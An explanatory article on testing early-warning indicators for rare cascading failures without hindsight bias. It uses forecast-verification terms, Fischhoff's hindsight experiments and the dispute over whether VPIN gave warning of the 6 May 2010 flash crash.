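# How to test early-warning indicators for rare cascading failures without hindsight bias

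## What makes an early-warning indicator valid?

An early-warning indicator is a number that people compute from data they already have and read as a sign that a failure is coming. Grid operators watch the load on their lines for signs of a blackout, and since the 1980s neurologists have searched brain recordings for a pattern that precedes epileptic seizures. Indicators matter most for rare failures that spread on their own, such as blackouts and market crashes, because there is little time to act once the damage starts to spread. Rarity also makes these indicators hard to test. A researcher may have only a handful of failures to study, and usually knows the date of each one.

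After any disaster, someone who looks through enough data will find a series that rose beforehand. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 series unrelated to the disaster and calls a series "high" when it is in the top 5 per cent of its past values. About 50 of them will be high on the day before the disaster, as on any other day. Each of the 50 will look like a warning on a chart, and the analyst will think of a plausible explanation for at least one. Researchers have argued over whether VPIN, a measure of one-sided trading, gave warning of the "flash crash" in US share prices on 6 May 2010 or only looks as if it did.

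### The basic terms

Four transformers feed a small town on a hot evening. If one overheats and cuts out, its load moves to the other three, and if those are already near their limits, they cut out too. The whole town goes dark, whereas losing only the first transformer would have darkened a quarter of it. This is a cascading failure, in which one part's breakdown makes others break down, so the damage spreads faster than the first shock explains.

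The town's engineer wants advance warning of such evenings. Her indicator is the load on the busiest transformer at five each afternoon, as a percentage of its rated capacity. Her target event is the failure she wants to predict. Outsiders must be able to agree whether it happened, so she defines it as a loss of power to more than half the town's homes between six o'clock and midnight. If she defined it as "serious trouble on the grid", almost anything could count after a bad night. She also sets a threshold of 90 per cent before the summer begins, and an alarm occurs when the five o'clock reading crosses it.

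Lead time is the time between the alarm and the target event, less any delay in obtaining the data. If a five o'clock reading triggers the alarm but reaches the engineer at half past five, and the blackout starts at eight, she has two and a half hours of lead time, although a chart drawn afterwards will seem to show three.

### Counting alarms and events

Suppose the engineer keeps records for 400 summer evenings, and the town has ten blackouts in that time. Every evening falls into one of four cells. (The numbers are invented.)

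| | Blackout | No blackout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 (hits) | 39 (false alarms) | 47 |
| No alarm | 2 (misses) | 351 (correct silences) | 353 |
| Total | 10 | 390 | 400 |

The base rate, which is how often the target event happens whatever the indicator reads, is 10 in 400, or 2.5 per cent of evenings. Four other figures describe the indicator:

- Hit rate, the share of target events that an alarm preceded: 8 / 10 = 80 per cent.
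- False alarm rate, the share of evenings without a blackout on which the alarm sounded: 39 / 390 = 10 per cent.
- False alarm ratio, the share of alarms that no blackout followed: 39 / 47 = 83 per cent.
- Precision, the share of alarms that a blackout did follow: 8 / 47 = 17 per cent, which is one minus the false alarm ratio.

The false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio are easy to confuse. The rate is the share of evenings without a blackout that had a false alarm, here 39 of 390, or 10 per cent. The ratio is the share of alarms that were false, here 39 of 47, or about 83 per cent. An engineer can therefore correctly report "10 per cent false alarms" while a resident correctly complains that about five alarms in six are false.

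The gap between the false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate is wide because blackouts are rare, and Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation. The gap is narrower for more common events. In a made-up year of rain forecasts from the Australian weather research body CAWCR, rain falls on 105 of 365 days. The false alarm ratio is 0.32 and the false alarm rate is 0.15, so the ratio is only about twice the rate.

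Specialists also confuse the two. A group of weather researchers published *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) to correct an earlier article in which they had written "rate" for "ratio". They also checked 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals that used the terms, and found that 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. They advised stating the calculation every time.

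None of these figures is enough alone. The engineer could raise her hit rate to 100 per cent by sounding the alarm every evening, or cut her false alarm rate to zero by never sounding it. Overall accuracy, the share of evenings on which alarm and outcome agreed, is an even worse guide to rare events. Her indicator scores (8 + 351) / 400, or about 90 per cent, but a broken meter that never triggers an alarm would score 97.5 per cent. A study that collects only past disasters has no data for the right-hand column of the table, so it can calculate only a hit rate.

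### Hindsight bias

Such a table is hard to fill in fairly for someone who already knows the outcome, because that knowledge affects which series they examine, where they put the threshold and what they count as an event. The underlying tendency is called hindsight bias. Once people know how something ended, they judge that ending to have been more likely than they would have beforehand.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Baruch Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003) is the classic demonstration of hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a description, about 150 words long, of an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some details favoured the British and others the Gurkhas. For example, the Gurkhas were few but fought well on their own ground, and the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses.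 One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which of four possible outcomes had occurred, a different one for each group, so three of those groups read something false. Everyone then divided 100 per cent among the four outcomes according to how likely each seemed, based on the passage. Each group in the version below had 20 people.

| Outcome | Average probability from students who had no outcome | Average probability from students who read that this outcome happened |
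|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Readers of the same passage judged each of four incompatible outcomes more likely when the last sentence said it had happened. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four different events, which gave 24 comparisons. The estimated probability rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Learning of an outcome roughly doubled its estimated odds, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. That is discouraging for anyone who studies rare disasters, though the least likely outcome he tested had started at about 6 per cent.

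Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant, and this is the part of the experiment closest to the problem of choosing an indicator. On a seven-point scale of relevance, the detail about officers learning caution averaged 5.78 among students who believed the British had won, 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 among those given no outcome. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who had found the same thing in the intelligence record before Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

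An outcome is evidence, so people arguably should revise their views when they learn how something ended. Fischhoff accepted that this could be reasonable for events that recur. His second experiment avoids much of this problem by giving 80 students an outcome and asking them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

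Replications of the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of repeated studies, lists a success by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered study of 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. The register lists a second failure, from 2024, but its reported finding matches theirs almost word for word, so the two may be one project. The size of the effect in this task is therefore uncertain, but much more research supports the bias itself. Fischhoff reviewed that research in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) and concluded that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them to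 reconstruct what they knew at the time might. Since resolving to be careful probably helps an analyst very little, it is safer to write down the indicator, the threshold and the target event before anyone knows the outcomes.

### Three claims

When people say that an indicator "gave warning" of a disaster, they may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest evidence is that the indicator was high before one particular disaster. In the engineer's table, this is one hit. It doesn't show how often the indicator was just as high on evenings when nothing happened, and the 50 unrelated series described earlier would all pass the same test. Adding more disasters helps, but the result can still depend on how the analyst processed the data. In *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, Bletery and Nocquet defend a signal they had found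 by combining all the GPS records from before earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. Critics suggested correcting the records for noise shared by whole networks of stations. Bletery and Nocquet confirm that the signal vanishes after this correction, but dispute whether the correction is sound.

A second claim is that the indicator is correlated with trouble in general. This is an improvement because it also covers quiet periods. But "trouble" is usually broader than the target event, and the indicator may move during the trouble instead of before it. A loose definition of success can also create a spurious correlation. Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues point out in *Seizure prediction* that the longer the period in which a seizure counts as predicted, the more often a useless predictor will be right. Around the turn of the century, many algorithms seemed able to predict seizures. A 2007 review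 found fundamental flaws in the methods behind those results, and under more rigorous tests the algorithms did no better than chance.

As a remedy, Kuhlmann and colleagues describe comparing each algorithm with a random predictor, which sounds the same number of alarms at random times. At least one seizure-warning system has since passed such a test. Its developers implanted electrodes in 15 people, used the first recordings to build an individual algorithm for nine of them, and ran those nine algorithms in real time for four months. All nine did better than chance, with hit rates between 54 and 100 per cent. For one person, the system caught all three seizures while showing its high-risk light 31 per cent of the time. A light that was on at random that often would catch all three about 3 times in 100. For another person, the system also caught all three seizures, but the light was on only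 3 per cent of the time, so luck is a far less likely explanation.

Beating chance is easy, however. The third claim, and the only one that makes the indicator a valid warning, is that it predicts the target event better than what people already knew. The benchmark for what people already knew is a simple, available predictor that the indicator has to beat. Weather forecasters include this comparison in their definition of skill, which CAWCR gives as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. The reference might be the long-run average or the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. CAWCR notes that random chance is usually not the best choice. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will nearly always be right, but it isn't useful because people already expect clear skies.

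The engineer's numbers show how much the second and third claims can differ. A blackout followed 8 of the 47 evenings with an alarm, but only 2 of the 353 without one. Blackouts were about 30 times as frequent after an alarm, which looks like strong evidence. She could also sort the same 400 evenings by each morning's weather forecast.

| | Evenings | Blackouts | Share with a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
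| Heat forecast, alarm | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Heat forecast, no alarm | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| No heat forecast, alarm | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| No heat forecast, no alarm | 343 | 0 | 0% |

Once she knows the forecast, the alarm doesn't change her estimate of the risk. On hot evenings the risk of a blackout is one in five whether or not the alarm sounds, and on other evenings the town had no blackouts. The whole thirtyfold difference arose because the load reading and the risk of a blackout both rose in hot weather. Her indicator has no incremental information, meaning that it predicts nothing beyond what the benchmarks already predict. The forecast was also available hours before the alarm.

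Medicine has long faced this problem because researchers keep proposing new blood tests and scans for heart disease. In *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models, Biomarkers*, a statement for the American Heart Association, Khan, Greenland and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a marker is associated with the disease from whether it improves prediction beyond established risk scores. They measure the improvement with the C-statistic, the probability that a person who later falls ill had a higher risk score than one who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Adding a measure of calcium in the coronary arteries to a standard risk score raised the C-statistic by 0.09. Adding non-HDL cholesterol, the kinds that damage arteries, to a base model raised it by less than 0.01, even though high levels account for an estimated 17 per cent of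 cases. So even a correct explanation of why an indicator should work does not show that it improves the forecast.

The improvement also has to hold in data that wasn't used to build the model. Khan and colleagues cite a review of 1,382 models for predicting cardiovascular disease, 58 per cent of which had never been tested on such data.

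## What does VPIN measure, and what was claimed for it?

VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, measures how one-sided recent trading has been, on the theory that one-sided trading drives away the firms that keep a market running. In *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued that VPIN had captured a growing danger in the hours and days before the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The crash made VPIN famous and is the best-known evidence for it.

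### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders use it to bet on the whole share market, or to insure against a fall, without trading shares in 500 separate companies. In May 2010 one contract was worth roughly $50,000.

Staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published the official account that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces its summary. Investors had been nervous all day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 2.5 per cent. Standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

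At 2:32 an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. The official report does not name the firm, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market. The firm's computer program was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster when other traders reacted to the selling by trading more. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the firm had used methods that took account of price and time, and its first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

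High-frequency traders, whose computers hold a position for seconds or minutes, were probably among the first buyers. At 2:41 they began to sell what they had bought, and the E-mini fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. With few other buyers left, they then passed the same contracts back and forth. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in those same seconds.

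The fall spread to individual shares in two ways. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares and funds, which pushed those prices down too. The sudden fall also triggered automatic pauses in the trading systems of many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares. Some of these firms returned with worse prices, and many withdrew altogether. Each firm that withdrew left more orders for the others to absorb, as with the town's transformers. For a few shares, the only quotes left were placeholders that nobody expected to use, and trades went through at a penny or at $100,000.

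The Chicago exchange's systems halted E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28, and the price then began to recover. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, put the fall at 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes and the rebound at 6.4 per cent in the next 23. Most shares were back at sensible prices by about 3:00. The Dow fell by as much as 998.5 points, its largest point decline within a day up to then, but closed down 348. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40.

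The official report treats the large sale as the trigger, but CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement on the report, saw "no one culprit". Many people blamed high-frequency trading. Kirilenko and colleagues checked this with records of every account that traded the main E-mini contract from 3 to 6 May. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. On the day of the crash, these accounts together rarely held more than about 4,000 contracts, much as on the three days before, and while prices were falling they adjusted their holdings in almost the same way as usual. The researchers concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could reach them. Outsiders will probably never check this result, because the records are confidential.

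Another possible contributor emerged almost five years later. On 21 April 2015 the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, with 22 counts, including fraud and market manipulation. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *2010 flash crash*, he had placed orders for thousands of E-minis just before the crash and planned to cancel them. This practice, called spoofing, makes selling pressure look greater than it is. His orders amounted to about $200 million in bets that the market would fall, and the CFTC concluded that he was "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalances" in the futures market.

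An indicator computed at noon could at most have shown that the market had become too fragile to absorb a huge sale, not that a firm would start one at 2:32.

### Why market makers fear informed traders

A market maker is a trader who offers to buy and to sell at any moment and earns the small gap between the two prices. Suppose she buys a share at $99.90 and sells it at $100.10. If her customers trade for reasons unrelated to the share's future price, she earns 20 cents on each pair of trades. But a customer who knows that the price is about to drop to $98 will sell to her at $99.90, and she will lose $1.90. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, call order flow "toxic" when market makers lose money this way, perhaps without realising it. If the losses continue, market makers may stop trading, and then even modest selling can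 move the price a long way.

Easley and O'Hara had been studying this problem for about 20 years, and VPIN adapts an earlier measure of theirs called PIN, the probability of informed trading. In their model, each trading period brings news with probability α. When there is news, informed traders send orders at an average rate μ, all in the same direction. Uninformed buyers and uninformed sellers each send orders at a rate ε whether there is news or not. The probability that the period's opening trade comes from an informed trader is

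PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

Suppose news arrives in 40 per cent of periods, informed traders send 50 orders when it does, and uninformed traders always send 40 buy orders and 40 sell orders. PIN is 20 / (20 + 80), or 0.2. If good and bad news are equally likely, the gap the market maker needs between her opening prices is PIN times the difference between the asset's good-news and bad-news values. With values of $102 and $98, she needs a gap of 80 cents. If PIN rises to 0.4 and she doesn't notice, her 80-cent gap is half of what she needs.

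Nobody can observe α, μ or ε directly, and the usual statistical methods for estimating them work poorly in very busy markets. VPIN instead approximates PIN by dividing the average difference between buys and sells by total volume. Uninformed buying and selling roughly cancel out, so the average difference is about αμ, the numerator of PIN. Total volume is αμ + 2ε, which is the denominator.

The word "informed" in the name is an interpretation, because the calculation uses no data on what anyone knew. A fund that sells heavily only to protect its existing shares, as the firm did on 6 May, creates the same imbalance as a trader with secret knowledge. Easley and colleagues accept this and define information broadly enough to include increased demand for such protection. VPIN counts only completed trades, so a spoofer's cancelled orders can affect it only by changing how other people trade.

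### How to calculate VPIN

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), the main critics of VPIN, detail the four-step procedure for the E-mini in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*.

1. Divide the record of trades into "buckets" of equal volume. The standard bucket holds 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's trading. If a trade overfills a bucket, the excess goes into the next.
2. Group the trades into short "time bars", usually of one minute.
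3. Estimate how much of each bar's volume was buying and how much was selling. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so "buying" here means that the buyer started the trade by accepting a price already on offer.
4. In each bucket, take the difference between sells and buys, ignore its sign, and divide by the bucket's volume. VPIN is the average of this figure over the last 50 buckets.

In symbols, with S and B for the sell and buy volume in each bucket, V for the bucket's size and n for the number of buckets,

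VPIN = (|S₁ − B₁| + |S₂ − B₂| + … + |Sₙ − Bₙ|) / (n × V)

The result lies between 0, for perfectly balanced buckets, and 1, for buckets that are all buying or all selling.

The two main versions of VPIN differ in the third step. TR-VPIN ("tick rule"), used in the first papers, labels a whole bar as buying if the price rose since the previous bar and as selling if it fell. If the price did not change, the bar takes the previous bar's label. Easley and colleagues adopted BV-VPIN ("bulk volume") in the 2012 paper. It splits each bar's volume between buying and selling. The share counted as buying is Z(ΔP/σ), where ΔP is the price change, σ is the standard deviation of such changes, and Z is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. If the price is unchanged, the volume is split evenly, and after a large rise, nearly all of it counts as buying.

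The table works through one invented bucket with both rules, taking σ as one index point.

| Minute | Contracts | Price change (points) | TR buys | TR sells | BV share bought | BV buys | BV sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | −1.00 | 0 | 8,000 | 16% | 1,280 | 6,720 |
| 2 | 12,000 | +0.50 | 12,000 | 0 | 69% | 8,280 | 3,720 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
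| 4 | 10,000 | −2.00 | 0 | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 9,800 |
| Total | 40,000 | | 22,000 | 18,000 | | 14,760 | 25,240 |

For the same trades, the tick rule gives slightly more buying than selling, an imbalance of 4,000 / 40,000, or 0.10, while the bulk rule gives much more selling than buying, an imbalance of 10,480 / 40,000, or 0.26. The results differ mainly because the tick rule counts all 22,000 contracts in minutes 2 and 3 as buying, based on one half-point rise.

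The gap can be even wider when trading is very fast. If a single minute fills a whole bucket, the tick rule always gives an imbalance of 1, while the bulk rule gives 0 if the price has not moved.

Both rules are approximations, and researchers dispute their accuracy. Easley and colleagues argue that labelling each trade correctly is hopeless in a modern market. On an average day in May 2010, traders changed the E-mini's quotes about 2.65 million times just by adding or cancelling orders.

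Three properties of the formula affect how VPIN behaves as a warning. First, it moves slowly, because each new bucket replaces only one of the 50. If the bucket above, at 0.26, replaces one at 0.11, VPIN rises by 0.003, and no single bucket can raise it by more than 0.02. Second, it uses the size of each imbalance but not its direction. A bucket of pure buying followed by one of pure selling counts as two extreme imbalances, although they cancel out, and a high reading does not show whether prices are more likely to jump or crash. Third, each reading covers a fixed volume of trading rather than a fixed period. Fifty buckets normally cover about a day, but on 6 May trading was so heavy that it filled 137, and some readings covered only a few hours.

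### What the authors claimed

Easley and colleagues presented VPIN to the public only after the crash of 6 May 2010. They filed a provisional patent application on 15 October and first posted their main paper online on 23 October, more than five months after the crash. Their VPIN readings for 6 May therefore come from a backtest, and they knew what had happened that afternoon when they published the readings.

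Their claims about timing soon reached the press. On 29 October Bloomberg quoted López de Prado, then head of high-frequency futures at the investment firm Tudor, as saying that VPIN could have anticipated "two hours in advance" a high probability of a "liquidity-induced event" (quoted in Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013, *Assessing VPIN Measurement of Order Flow Toxicity Using Perfect Trade Classification*). A Cornell University release of 3 December announced that such crashes were "now predictable" and quoted O'Hara as saying that the measure had hit "historic levels" an hour or more beforehand (Glaser, 2010, *Metric predicts stock market 'flash' crashes*).

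The most precise claim, which Andersen and Bondarenko quote in order to dispute it, comes from the 2011 paper on the crash. According to that paper, VPIN was at its highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 p.m., and the crash began at 2:32. In the 2012 paper, Easley and colleagues return to the longer interval, reporting that VPIN crossed its 90th percentile at least two hours before the crash with each of three labelling methods.

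These claims could all be true, but they imply very different lead times. If the alarm is a record high at 2:30, it came two minutes before the large sale began and 11 minutes before the steepest fall. If the alarm is the 90th percentile, it came two hours earlier, but by definition a tenth of all readings are above that level. Nobody had announced a threshold before 6 May, so there is no independent way to tell when the alarm sounded. The percentiles in the 2012 paper's main estimates also involve look-ahead, because the sample runs from January 2008 to June 2011, 13 months past the crash. This may matter little, because the paper reports nearly identical distributions of VPIN before and after the crash.

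VPIN's developers also made the broader claim that it predicts volatility, meaning the size of price swings in either direction. The usual benchmark is the VIX, an index that uses option prices to infer how much volatility traders expect over the next 30 days. According to Andersen and Bondarenko's summary of the early papers, VPIN's developers reported that TR-VPIN moved ahead of the VIX before, during and after the crash, and suggested that it was the better and more timely guide to short-term volatility. In their 2012 paper, they call VPIN a useful indicator of "short-term, toxicity-induced volatility". Such volatility is much more common than flash crashes, so researchers can test this claim on far more data, but confirming it would not establish that VPIN predicts crashes.

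The 2012 paper adds a second case, from 14 March 2011, during the nuclear crisis at Fukushima in Japan. VPIN had reached its 97th percentile by 3 p.m., and the S&P 500 future lost about 2.5 per cent between 6 and 11 that evening. The case is useful because trading was light, unlike on 6 May, but it is only one hit, chosen after the fall had happened.

### Proposed uses

*The Exchange of Flow Toxicity* (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, January 2011) proposed a futures contract on VPIN itself, partly as insurance for market makers. The patent application, *Systems and Methods for Controlling Electronic Exchange Behavior* (Lopez de Prado, O'Hara and Easley, 2012), gives an example contract that pays $5,000 multiplied by a function of VPIN at the end of the day. With VPIN itself as the function, a market maker who buys at 0.25 gains $1,250 per contract if VPIN ends the day at 0.50. That gain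 would offset some of her trading losses, so she might stay in the market instead of withdrawing when others most need her.

The authors also wanted exchanges and regulators to act on VPIN. In June 2010 US exchanges had begun to introduce circuit breakers, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent within the previous five. López de Prado told Bloomberg that circuit breakers stop an infection only once it is "already widespread". The patent application suggests halting the market when the price of the VPIN contract passes a set level, such as its 90th percentile. It also describes a gentler system, in which the exchange would favour buy orders over sell orders in matching trades when VPIN is high. In one version the exchange waits until VPIN has stayed high for some time, to avoid reacting to false positives.

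The authors disclosed in the 2012 paper that they had applied for a patent and had a financial interest in VPIN, and that the name was a trademark of Tudor, López de Prado's employer. This makes independent tests more valuable, though it isn't evidence that the measure fails. Each false alarm that halted trading would also impose costs on everyone in the market.

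## Was VPIN unusually high before the 2010 crash?

VPIN was high on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, but probably not at a record. Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated it from the Chicago exchange's trade data and found that it set its record only after the crash had subsided. Just before the crash, TR-VPIN stood at a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days, or about once a month. VPIN's developers reply that how long it stayed high matters, not whether it had briefly been higher.

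### When did the record come?

The developers use New York time and the critics use Chicago time, so 13:30 in the critics' papers is 2:30 p.m. in the developers'. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, quote the developers' 2011 timeline and compare it with their own readings. The table gives both accounts of TR-VPIN in New York time.

| New York time | Developers' account | Critics' account |
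|---|---|---|
| 11:55 a.m. | Above the 90th percentile | – |
| 1:08 p.m. | Above the 95th percentile | – |
| 1:30 p.m. | – | 95.3rd percentile |
| 2:30 p.m. | Highest level in the E-mini's history | 0.53, the 98.5th percentile |
| 2:32 p.m. | Crash begins | – |
| About 3:00 p.m. | – | Record, between 0.66 and 0.74 |

The accounts agree for most of the day. In both, VPIN rises steadily, and in the critics' version it goes from below 0.40 in early trading to 0.53 just before the crash. The critics' total for contracts traded that day also matches the one Kirilenko and colleagues took from confidential records. The accounts disagree about how the 2:30 reading compares with the past.

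VPIN rose sharply after 2:30 because trading volume did. Between 2:40 and 2:55, traders filled each bucket in less than a minute, which pushes the tick rule's imbalance close to 1. A chart with one point per day would show a record on 6 May whether or not it came early enough to warn anyone, and only intraday readings show that it came too late.

The choice of starting trade probably doesn't explain why Andersen and Bondarenko found no record VPIN before the crash. Starting the first bucket at a different trade changes every later bucket, and so the VPIN readings, but two checks found only small differences. Andersen and Bondarenko calculated 400 versions of TR-VPIN for 6 May, each starting 100 contracts after the one before. At 2:30 the versions ranged from 0.52 to 0.56, and none had reached a record. Easley and colleagues ran a similar check on 1,000 versions of BV-VPIN. The standard deviation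 of the differences averaged 0.015 and was just above 0.02 on the day of the crash.

In their 2012 paper, the developers make a narrower claim, that VPIN reached its highest level in the sample on 6 May, without giving a time. This is compatible with the critics' finding. But they still suggest in a footnote that the firm behind the large sale should have avoided a market with "record high levels of toxicity". The "history" in which VPIN set its record would also have covered less than two and a half years, because the critics' data start in January 2008 and the critics describe the developers' original sample as similar.

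### How many earlier days were as high?

A VPIN level below the record could still be a useful warning if it was rare. Andersen and Bondarenko looked at the sample's roughly 605 trading days before the crash and counted those on which VPIN at some point exceeded its level at 2:30 on 6 May. They repeated the count for 1:30 because several accounts put the warning an hour before the crash. The management magazine strategy+business, for example, reported that some of the highest readings in recent history came then.

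| Reading on 6 May | Version | Percentile of all readings | Earlier days with a higher reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:30 p.m. | TR-VPIN | 95.3 | 71 (11.7%) |
| 1:30 p.m. | BV-VPIN | 78.7 | 189 (31.2%) |
| 2:30 p.m. | TR-VPIN | 98.5 | 26 (4.3%) |
| 2:30 p.m. | BV-VPIN | 94.7 | 49 (8.1%) |

These counts favor VPIN because they use the highest threshold that would have caught the crash. A lower one would have triggered alarms on at least as many earlier days. An hour of warning from BV-VPIN would have required a threshold that it had crossed on nearly a third of earlier days. BV-VPIN's reading was the less unusual of the two at both times.

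VPIN had all of each earlier day to reach the level, but only until 2:30 on 6 May. This puts VPIN at a disadvantage, but the full day is the right basis for counting false alarms because a working alarm could sound at any hour. The totals also don't show how many of the days fell during the 2008–09 financial crisis, when BV-VPIN was high for long periods. The alarms would be easier to excuse if they were concentrated in the crisis rather than spread evenly over quiet months.

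The two sides also disagree about BV-VPIN well before 2:30. Easley and colleagues report that it was above its 90th percentile by about 12:30, while the critics put it at only the 78.7th an hour later. The cause of this gap is unclear, but the choice of sample period explains little of it, because in Easley and colleagues' data the 90th percentile is 0.305 for the period before the crash and 0.312 for the whole sample.

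### What does a 99th-percentile reading mean?

A VPIN reading at the 99th percentile is higher than 99 per cent of all readings, but the percentile doesn't show how many days have readings that high, because VPIN has about 50 readings on an average day. Andersen and Bondarenko give the example of 500 trading days, which would produce 25,000 readings, with 250 of them in the top 1 per cent. Those 250 could all fall on five days, or one day every five months, if they came in unbroken runs, or on 100 days, or one day a week, if they were scattered.

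The true figure lies between these extremes. If the readings were independent, the share of days with at least one in the top 1 per cent would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent. But consecutive readings share 49 of their 50 buckets, so high readings tend to cluster on fewer days. To find out how many, Andersen and Bondarenko ranked the days by their highest BV-VPIN reading. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, assuming 250 trading days a year.

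| Percentile among all readings | Percentile among daily maxima | Share of days with an alarm | Alarm days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 83.8 | 16.2% | about 40 |
| 95 | 91.6 | 8.4% | about 21 |
| 99 | 96.9 | 3.1% | about 8 |

BV-VPIN was close to its 95th percentile when the crash began, a level it reached about once every 12 trading days. VPIN's developers gave the example of halting trading at the 90th percentile, which on these figures would have stopped the market on about 40 days a year.

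A reading can also be well below the record and have almost the same percentile as the record. In the developers' data, a BV-VPIN of 0.45 is at the 99.1st percentile and one of 0.50 is at the 99.5th.

### Was the high level sustained?

VPIN's developers argue in their published rejoinder that isolated higher readings in the past are "not relevant", because VPIN had stayed above its 99 per cent level for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko quote this passage to dispute it.

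The argument is sensible because Easley and colleagues had already proposed in 2012 that market makers withdraw when toxic trading persists, not at the first high reading. They had found that even when VPIN was in its top 5 per cent, the price moved by no more than 0.25 per cent over the next bucket about 40 per cent of the time. If persistence drives market makers away, an earlier day with one brief spike above 0.53 is a poor comparison for 6 May, and a count of daily maxima would not distinguish the two.

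The critics therefore counted long spells as well. Because VPIN was rising, the level it had held for a full hour by 2:30 was roughly its 1:30 reading. TR-VPIN had stayed above that level for at least an hour on 39 earlier days (6.4 per cent), and BV-VPIN on 131 (21.7 per cent). Requiring a full hour cuts the TR-VPIN count from 71 days to 39, but that is still more than the 26 days on which TR-VPIN had exceeded its 2:30 reading. The sustained level was thus less unusual than the final reading, so the warning looks weaker under the developers' argument.

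The critics also could not reproduce the 99 per cent figure. They calculated that neither version was at that level at 1:30 or 2:30. In the developers' own timeline, VPIN passed the 95th percentile at 1:08. To spend more than an hour above the 99th before 2:32, it would have had to rise from the 95th to the 99th in less than 24 minutes. That is possible, but the critics' TR-VPIN was still at 95.3 at 1:30.

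Easley and colleagues complain more generally that the critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate". The same sentence appears in the first version of their reply, from May 2012. The 2011 claim of a record was about TR-VPIN, so anyone checking that claim has to use it. The complaint would be fair if the critics had dismissed BV-VPIN after testing only TR-VPIN, but their published article tests both. They say the journal's editors helped them get details of how to calculate BV-VPIN. The critics themselves chose to rank days instead of readings, but this doesn't change the developers' formula.

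Comparing the two series reading by reading could settle much of this. In 2013 Andersen and Bondarenko offered theirs to any interested researcher.

### What could anyone have known that day?

The day counts compare 6 May only with earlier days, so they avoid the look-ahead in the developers' 2012 percentiles. The critics' own percentiles may have the same look-ahead, because their data run to July 2010 and they do not say whether the percentiles or the table of daily maxima leave out the weeks after the crash.

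The developers' evidence that later data make little difference does not cover the 95th and 99th percentiles, which are the levels in dispute. Easley and colleagues compare VPIN's distribution before and after the crash only up to the 90th percentile, which rises from 0.305 to 0.318. At that percentile, the later data make the developers' claim slightly harder to support, because they raise the level that VPIN had to reach on 6 May.

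Even the day counts involve some hindsight, because the bucket size and the standard deviation in BV-VPIN both come from the whole sample. An observer on 6 May would have had to estimate them from earlier data. The effect is probably small, since the sample ends less than three months after the crash.

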